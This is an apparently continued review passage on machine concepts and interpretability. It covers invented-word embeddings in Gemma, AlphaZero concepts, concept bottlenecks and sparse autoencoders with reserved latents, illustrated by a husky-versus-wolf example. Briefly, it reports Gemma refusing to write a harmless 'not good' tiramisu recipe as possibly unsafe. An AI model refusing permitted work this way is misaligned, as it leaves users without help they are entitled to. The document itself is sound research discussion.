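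Hewitt and colleagues propose new words as a solution. They compare machine concepts to the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time and can be mixed with hate. An English speaker can learn what *jeong* means, but translating it as "affection" loses most of the meaning. Hewitt and colleagues don't dispute that a long description might suffice for any concept, but they argue that people can't think or talk efficiently with a paragraph in place of a word. People also can't combine a paragraph with other words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

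Hewitt and colleagues also built a way to add invented words to a language model. They give each word its own embedding, put the word in prompts, and give the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding to make the preferred answers more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Two of the three tests used new words to teach a Gemma model human concepts. The first concept was answer length. When asked in ordinary language for an answer of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied on the test prompts. It complied much more often when "ensure" in the request was replaced with a new word trained on answers of the right length. The second concept was variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of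 including a randomly chosen number, while ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became far more varied.

Both tests show that an invented word can control a model, but they are weak evidence that the model's concepts differ from human ones. Gemma may represent length much as people do and still be bad at producing long answers, just as a person can know what a handstand is without being able to do one.

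The third test went from machine to human. Gemma rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word on its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers, so that the word meant "good" by Gemma's standards. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The average ratings were 3.8 and 3.2. The difference is small, but Gemma had a strong bias towards giving a 4.

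This is a good way to explore a concept before deciding what it means. But people learned from the test that Gemma rates effusive answers highly and refusals poorly, which they could say in ordinary English. To show that a new word adds to H, someone would have to teach it to people and find that they then predict Gemma's ratings better than people given only the English description.

### Whether the gap will close

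Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the gap will disappear as models grow. Supporters of that view argue that language models could barely produce a coherent paragraph a few years ago and now write poems, code and emails, so they must have acquired many human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, for reasons that people can't follow. They also expect machines that outperform people to widen the gap, because such machines will do things that people don't yet know how to do.

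The two sides may be talking about different quantities. Suppose people have 100 concepts and an early model has 60, of which 40 are shared. A later model has 200, of which 90 are shared. The fraction of human concepts that the model has rises from 40% to 90%, as the first view predicts, and the number of machine-only concepts rises from 20 to 110, as Hewitt and colleagues predict. Better poems and emails are evidence about the fraction of human concepts a model has, but they are almost no evidence about the number of machine-only concepts.

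A more pessimistic view is that some machine concepts are untranslatable. *Jeong* is untranslatable in a weak sense, because it has no English equivalent, but English speakers can learn it. In a stronger sense, a concept would be untranslatable if no practical amount of teaching enabled people to recognise it in new cases. People might still be able to write such a concept down. For example, a rule that adds up 4,000 numbers, each with a different weight, fits in a file, but nobody could apply it by looking at a photograph.

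AlphaZero's concepts don't help much in judging how common untranslatable concepts are, because the teachability filter discarded whatever the earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from a few examples. Many of the discarded vectors were probably familiar or useless, but the filter would tend to discard any untranslatable concepts too. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be untranslatable, or the players might have been unlucky with the four puzzles for each.

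Chess would be a good domain for testing these views against each other, since AlphaZero's developers saved versions of it from different stages of its training. Researchers could use the same method and settings to extract concepts from a weak version, one at grandmaster level and one far beyond it. They would keep every concept that helped the program to play, including those that were hard for other networks to learn. Strong players would then try puzzles for each concept before being taught it. The concepts they could already apply would count as shared between humans and the machine.

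If scale closes the gap, the number of concepts that players can't apply should fall with each version, even after the program passes grandmaster level. The number should instead rise once the program is stronger than the players if Hewitt and colleagues are right. The researchers would then teach the unfamiliar concepts to some players and give others unrelated lessons from AlphaZero. Half of those taught the concepts would also get an invented name for each one, to test whether a name helps them discuss it and combine it with other ideas.

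Failure to learn a concept would not prove it untranslatable, because better teaching might work. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount of time and showed them only AlphaZero's lines. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to find out why their ideas fail. If another network could learn a concept but strong players still couldn't apply it after months of such practice, it would be a much better candidate for an untranslatable concept than any of the five.

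## The case for combining supervision and discovery

Supporters of combined methods argue that supervision and discovery can each supply what the other lacks. Labels specify what a concept means, but they cover only the concepts people think of. Extraction finds many more, though researchers must still work out what those concepts mean. Labelled scans help a doctor check that a direction in a network represents what she means by an aneurysm, but labels could not have given the engineer with the wolf detector the idea of checking for snow.

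Some evidence supports each half of this argument. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looked at lists of concepts that a language model wrote for photographs of skin lesions. The lists often included things that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch", or that these photographs didn't contain, such as "medical report".

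Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, found gaps in unsupervised discovery too. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar activations. They gave each latent the best-fitting name from a list and counted how many of the names they had used. With a list of about 1,200 simple visual concepts, they used 96% of the names. With two longer lists of concepts for the photographs they had trained the SAE on, they used 73% and 55%. The count probably exaggerates the gaps, because each latent gets only one name. If "snow" fits every snowy latent slightly better than "snowfield", "snowfield" counts as missing. Still, a user can't assume that an SAE has a latent for every concept on her list.

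Researchers can combine the two approaches by building a bottleneck from extracted concepts, reserving part of an SAE for labelled concepts, or using extraction only to suggest which concepts to label.

### Bottlenecks built from extracted concepts

Most concept bottlenecks start from a list of concepts. In 2024, Rao and colleagues introduced discover-then-name bottlenecks, which find the concepts first and name them afterwards. They trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for pictures and named each latent after the text whose activation was closest to the latent's atom. The latents then served as the bottleneck, and a linear classifier predicted the answer from them. This naming method needs no labels, but it works only with CLIP. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from CLIP with an SAE, but it names them by having a language model that accepts images summarise the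 pictures that score highest on each concept.

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that works with other image networks. It extracts concept vectors with CRAFT, the method with no negative numbers, and measures the cosine similarity between a photograph's activation and each vector. It then subtracts a learned threshold for each concept, keeps the *k* highest results and sets the rest to zero. A linear classifier with few nonzero weights predicts the answer from these results.

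For example, suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.50 with fur, 0.45 with snow, 0.30 with pointed ears and 0.05 with grass. The thresholds are 0.40 for fur, whose similarity is high in every photograph, 0.10 for snow, 0.10 for ears and 0 for grass. Subtracting them leaves 0.10, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, so with *k* = 2 the classifier receives only snow and ears. Without this selection, nearly every concept would affect every answer, because an activation is rarely at an exact right angle to a concept vector.

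On ImageNet, an average of 42 of the 3,000 extracted concepts were active per photograph, compared with 4,238 in a label-free bottleneck, whose list of concepts came from a language model. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the extracted concepts (79.3%) than with the label-free bottleneck (78.1%). The original network reached 80.9%.

Neither Rao's method nor Schrodi's uses concept labels for training. De Santis and colleagues add them:

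1. They train an SAE on the network's activations for its own training pictures and discard latents that almost never activate.
2. They show the language model GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate a latent, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the second group resemble the first. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, which can't be the name of a class, and the researchers merge latents whose names mean nearly the same.
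3. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 pictures for each concept as containing it or not. About half of them activated the latent.
4. The researchers train new concept detectors on these labels, and a linear classifier that predicts the answer from the detectors' scores.

De Santis and colleagues include the third step because they consider a latent's name only a hypothesis about what it responds to. Since the name may be wrong, they train a detector for whatever the name means instead of putting the latent itself into the bottleneck. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet.

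To limit concept leakage, they compare bottlenecks that rely on equally few concepts. A concept's contribution to a class is the size of its score times its weight. They count how many concepts it takes to make up 95% of the total contribution. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the three largest make up 9.6, so the count is 3. These are the accuracies when the average count is 5:

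| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted and labelled (De Santis and colleagues) | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Language-model list, labelled by an object detector | 69.1% | 64.6% | not tested |
| Language-model list, scored with CLIP | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-name, better of two versions | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| No bottleneck (original network) | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

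The extracted concepts did best in every test, but the bottleneck still lost almost 7 points on skin lesions. The concept names also mattered less when more concepts contributed. Replacing the bird concepts with random words clearly lowered accuracy with three to five contributing concepts, but accuracy stayed about the same with ten or more.

Engineers Ireland quotes Andreas Hotho, a data scientist who didn't take part in the work, as saying that bottlenecks drawn from a model's own mechanisms offer a path to explanations "more faithful to the model". This is plausible, but the bottleneck is a new model. It keeps the original network's earlier layers and replaces the end with parts trained to predict the correct answer, regardless of what the original network would have predicted. If the husky network relied heavily on snow, a bottleneck built from it could learn to give snow little weight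 and use the ears instead. Its explanations would then be correct for its own answers but would mislead an engineer who wanted to understand the original network.

### Latents reserved for labelled concepts

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides up the SAE's latents without changing the model. It reserves one latent for each labelled concept and leaves thousands of others free to represent everything else.

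They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after training it on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The one-step questions asked for one of six kinds of fact about a person, such as birth date, university or employer. These kinds were the concepts to detect, so the SAE had six reserved latents and 10,000 free ones. The two-step questions combined two of 20 relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" For these, the SAE had 20 reserved latents and 100,000 free ones.

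Training starts with 100 passes through the data without labels, so that the SAE learns to rebuild activations. Another 500 passes then minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ₁*L*(sparsity) + λ₂*L*(label) + λ₃*L*(overlap) + λ₄*L*(answer).

The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE. The label term turns the reserved latents' activations into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct concept. Suppose there are only two reserved latents, university and birth city, with activations of 2 and 0. The probability of "university" is *e*²/(*e*² + 1) = 0.88. If the question is about a university, the penalty is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. If it is about a birth city, the penalty is −ln 0.119 = 2.13.

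The overlap term is high when reserved and free latents rise and fall together, which discourages the free latents from copying a labelled concept. For the answer term, a small extra network predicts the first token of the answer from the reserved latent's activation. This is meant to make the latent useful, but as a side effect, the strength of the "university" latent may encode which university the question is about, as well as whether it is about one.

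In the middle layer, the most active reserved latent was the correct one for every test question and for 91% of questions with new wording. The researchers then tried to change the model's answers by adding atoms to the activation. For example, they added the "university" atom, scaled by two, during a question about someone's birth date and checked whether the model named that person's university instead. These swaps worked 84.7% of the time in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 94.8%. When the atom was scaled by ten, success fell to 23%. When a swap failed at the lower strength, the model still gave the right kind of answer three times out of four, such as a university the person hadn't attended.

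The two-step results are much weaker. The reserved latents identified both relations perfectly, but at best 7.9% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary SAE, 1.5–2.7% succeeded, about the same as picking one of the 60 possible names at random.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar division to image networks and gives its reserved units more detailed labels. One model detects whether a concept such as "beard" is in a photograph, and another outlines where it is. The reserved units learn to predict both and to rebuild as much of the activation as they can. The researchers then train 36 free units on the remainder.

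Ding and colleagues used only facial concepts for one set of photographs, so the reserved units should rebuild the face better than the background. In three layers of one network, the reconstruction error was 40–47% larger for the background than for the face. In an earlier supervised method whose labels didn't include location, the two errors were about equal. Ding and colleagues also took photographs of men that a network had classified as women, raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple", and reported that this corrected the answer. This is evidence that the scores can control the network's answer, but it doesn't provide a way to repair a classifier in use, because they had to know the right answer to decide whether to raise or lower the scores. Their evidence that the free units still discover concepts is four examples found by hand.

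Kulkarni and colleagues start from a trained SAE instead. They score each latent for how well a name fits it and how well it steers the output, and keep the 30,000 with the best combined scores. They then add new latents only for concepts on the user's list that those 30,000 don't cover.

All three methods leave room for concepts that nobody listed, but El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) use only listed concepts in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a fixed set of concepts, such as blond hair, a gun or being on horseback. Each concept has ten numbers of its own, which are the same for every prompt that contains the concept and zero for every other prompt. They trained these numbers together with a decoder to reconstruct the prompts' activations.

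This design lets a user combine concepts that never occurred together in training. The researchers changed dark hair to blond for blue-eyed characters, in settings where no training prompt had that combination. All of the more than 50 images they checked had the right hair colour, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

However, a concept that isn't on the list has no numbers of its own. If the list includes "wolf" but not "snow", and every prompt with a wolf also mentions snow, the ten numbers for "wolf" will represent both, and using the "wolf" concept will also make snow appear. With free latents, training can give snow its own latent if snow also occurs without wolves.

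### From a proposed concept to an intervention

The engineer can also use the two approaches one after the other. She extracts a candidate concept, defines it with new labelled examples, trains a probe to detect it, and intervenes to test whether the network uses it.

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, then ranks the latents by how much more active they are when the network predicts "wolf". Latent 2,317 ranks near the top. The photographs that activate it most show wolves in snow, so it might represent wolves, snow, winter or pale backgrounds.

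To tell these apart, she collects 100 photographs of each combination of animal and ground, plus 100 of white sand. The latent is active on these shares of them:

| Photographs | Latent active |
|---|---|
| Wolves in snow | 92% |
| Huskies in snow | 88% |
| Wolves on grass | 6% |
| Huskies on grass | 4% |
| White sand, no animal | 35% |

"Wolf" is the wrong name for the latent. "Snow" fits much better, though the latent also responds to some white sand. The engineer decides that sand doesn't count as snow, labels the photographs accordingly and trains a probe. The probe is 95% accurate on photographs from another source and rarely classifies sand as snow. She now has a direction for snow as she defines it, so she no longer needs the latent.

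Before she intervenes, she writes down that if the network uses snow, removing the direction should make it call fewer snowy huskies wolves and should hardly affect animals on grass. The network initially calls 40 of the 100 snowy huskies wolves. Removing the direction reduces this number to 12 and hardly changes the answers for animals on grass. Removing random directions leaves the number between 38 and 41.

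She also pastes the same huskies onto grass, and the network classifies 10 of them as wolves. This second test doesn't depend on her direction, so it guards against an intervention that works by a route the network doesn't normally use. If changing the background had changed the classifications but removing the direction had not, she would conclude that the network relies on the background and that her direction had failed to capture it.

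Finally, she pastes the huskies onto white sand. If the network calls 30 of them wolves, it is probably using something broader than snow, such as pale ground. She can change the definition, relabel the photographs and repeat the last two steps. She would have been less likely to notice that "snow" was slightly wrong if she had worked from a list of concepts written in advance.

As Peng and colleagues argue, an SAE can help find an unknown concept even if it isn't a good detector. Even if this SAE had merged snow and pointed ears into one latent, the photographs would still have suggested snow. Following up a latent mainly requires her time and labels, so she can do it for ten or twenty latents but not thousands. If snow isn't visible in any of those, she will miss it again.

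Wang and colleagues' work on the toxic persona is close to this sequence. They found the latent with an SAE, tested its name on jailbreaks that a language model had labelled, and tested its effect by steering. The main difference is that they kept using the latent instead of training a probe to replace it. De Santis and colleagues give an example that resembles the last step. Their bottleneck misclassified a skin lesion because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the answer. But this was a single picture, and they intervened on the bottleneck, so the result doesn't show what the original network used.

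### Gains over either approach alone

A combination is worth the extra work only if it does better than labels alone and extraction alone. Two of the six studies compare their method with both:

| Method | Against labelled or listed concepts alone | Against extraction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues | More accurate than most lists | Is itself extraction alone |
| De Santis and colleagues | More accurate than two kinds of list | More accurate, but with a different network underneath |
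| Yang and colleagues | Better than a linear probe at two-step swaps | Better than an ordinary SAE |
| Ding and colleagues | Better at locating concepts | No figures |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Not compared | Better names and steering |
| El Harzli and colleagues | Not compared | Not compared |

Schrodi and colleagues improved most clearly on human labels. Their bottleneck was 75.0% accurate on the bird photographs, against 60.1% for one that used annotated concepts. It was half a percentage point less accurate than a method that used a language model's list and an object detector, but De Santis and colleagues showed that this method leaks badly in its original form. It looks for each concept only in pictures of the classes the concept is supposed to belong to, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. It nearly matched the original network even when random words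 replaced the concepts.

However, these results favor extraction and don't show that adding labels helps. De Santis and colleagues add labels, but the extraction-only method in their comparison has to use CLIP, while theirs uses a network trained for the task. To measure what the labels contribute, they would need to compare their method with a bottleneck that uses their own SAE's latents directly.

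Kulkarni and colleagues report average improvements of 32% in how well names fit the latents and 14.5% in steering. For one of their models, the score for names rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and one of the steering scores rose from 0.198 to 0.261. But the latents kept from the original SAE scored 0.238 and 0.263 by themselves, so nearly all of that improvement came from deleting latents with low scores, which raises the average almost automatically. The added latents had better-fitting names than the ones that were kept but steered less well. They are useful mainly because they cover concepts that the user asked for, which an average over latents doesn't measure.

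Only Yang and colleagues compare their method with both alternatives on the same underlying network, and even their method succeeded on at most 7.9% of the two-step swaps. The linear probe was also a weak baseline, since probes steered worst in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The difference in means, which uses the same labels, would have been a fairer comparison.

### Reserved latents for unused concepts

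A reserved latent can learn any labelled concept that is readable from the activations, whether or not the model uses that concept. A latent reserved for "evening" would probably detect evening well in the husky network, even though the network's output doesn't depend on the time of day.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between latents and concepts comes from how they trained the latents and may not reflect how the model represents the concepts. Yet they also suggest that an active latent can show whether the model is using the corresponding relation. Their two-step results give good reason to doubt this, because the latents detected every relation but gave almost no control over the answers. The model must represent the relations somehow, since it needs them to answer the questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many positions in the text,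 so changing one position isn't enough. If they are right, a latent can be active when the model uses a relation, even if the model doesn't rely on that latent to find the answer.

Supporters can reply that reserved latents at least make the test easy. Each one has a known meaning and a fixed place in the SAE, so a researcher can intervene on all of them and report which have an effect. A few controls would help, such as a latent for "evening" in a network whose answers are known not to depend on it. If raising that latent changes the answers as much as raising "snow" does, the interventions are probably too strong or affect the answers through an unusual pathway.

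### Copies among the free latents

The free latents may also learn the labelled concept. Suppose the SAE has a reserved latent for snow, but three free latents also respond to snow. An engineer who sets the reserved latent to zero will leave most of the information about snow in place, and may conclude that the network doesn't use the concept.

This is a particular risk in Yang and colleagues' method because the free latents train first, without labels to keep snow out of them. Without the overlap term, the reserved latents still identified 69% of the questions with new wording, but only 4.6% of swaps worked. Ding and colleagues train their reserved units first, so training puts less pressure on the free units to learn what the reserved units already rebuild.

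Penalising overlap can also damage correct latents. Suppose 90 of 100 wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, but only 10 of 100 huskies do. A perfect snow latent and a perfect wolf latent then have a correlation of 0.8. The overlap term treats the wolf latent as a partial copy of the snow latent, and training may distort it to lower the penalty. The labels would then have made the snow concept clearer but the wolf concept, which the SAE had found correctly, less clear.

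The engineer can avoid this by training on equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and ground, which brings the correlation to zero. She can look for remaining copies by training a probe for snow on the free latents alone. A low overlap score can miss copies, because two free latents can each be uncorrelated with snow and still reveal it together, like the coin tosses in the completeness example.

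### Names from a vision-language model

Extraction was supposed to go beyond the concepts people think of. But when GPT-4.1 names the latents, it describes them in human vocabulary, and its mistakes become part of the explanation. De Santis and colleagues found several names related to skin tone among the concepts for ordinary moles. They suspect that the highlighting drew attention to the skin around the mole and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it. A doctor might reasonably take such a name as a sign that the network treats patients differently by skin colour. Schrodi and colleagues found that many of GPT-4o's descriptions of abstract concepts were poor, so they corrected or replaced them by hand.

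Labelling can make the problem harder to see. If a latent responds to pale ground, GPT-4.1 may name it "snow" and then label white sand "no snow". The new detector will learn to distinguish snow from sand, and its name will be accurate. But the explanation will no longer include the network's own concept, which covered both.

One reply is that words come in later than they do when researchers start with a list of concepts. The network's activations determine the candidate concepts and the language model only describes them, so it can propose "snow" even if no one suspected it. When GPT-4.1 labels new pictures, De Santis and colleagues also show it the 25 pictures that activate the latent most, so the labels don't depend on the name alone. Schrodi and colleagues represent concepts by pictures and treat names as optional.

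Pictures preserve more of a concept than a name does, but someone still has to decide which new pictures show the same concept. The engineer could do this for pale ground even before she had a name for it. For a concept like the ones from AlphaZero, a person might need lessons before she could label new examples, and if the concept is untranslatable, she could never label them. Researchers could still intervene on the extracted direction and see what changes, but they would have no labels to check its meaning against.
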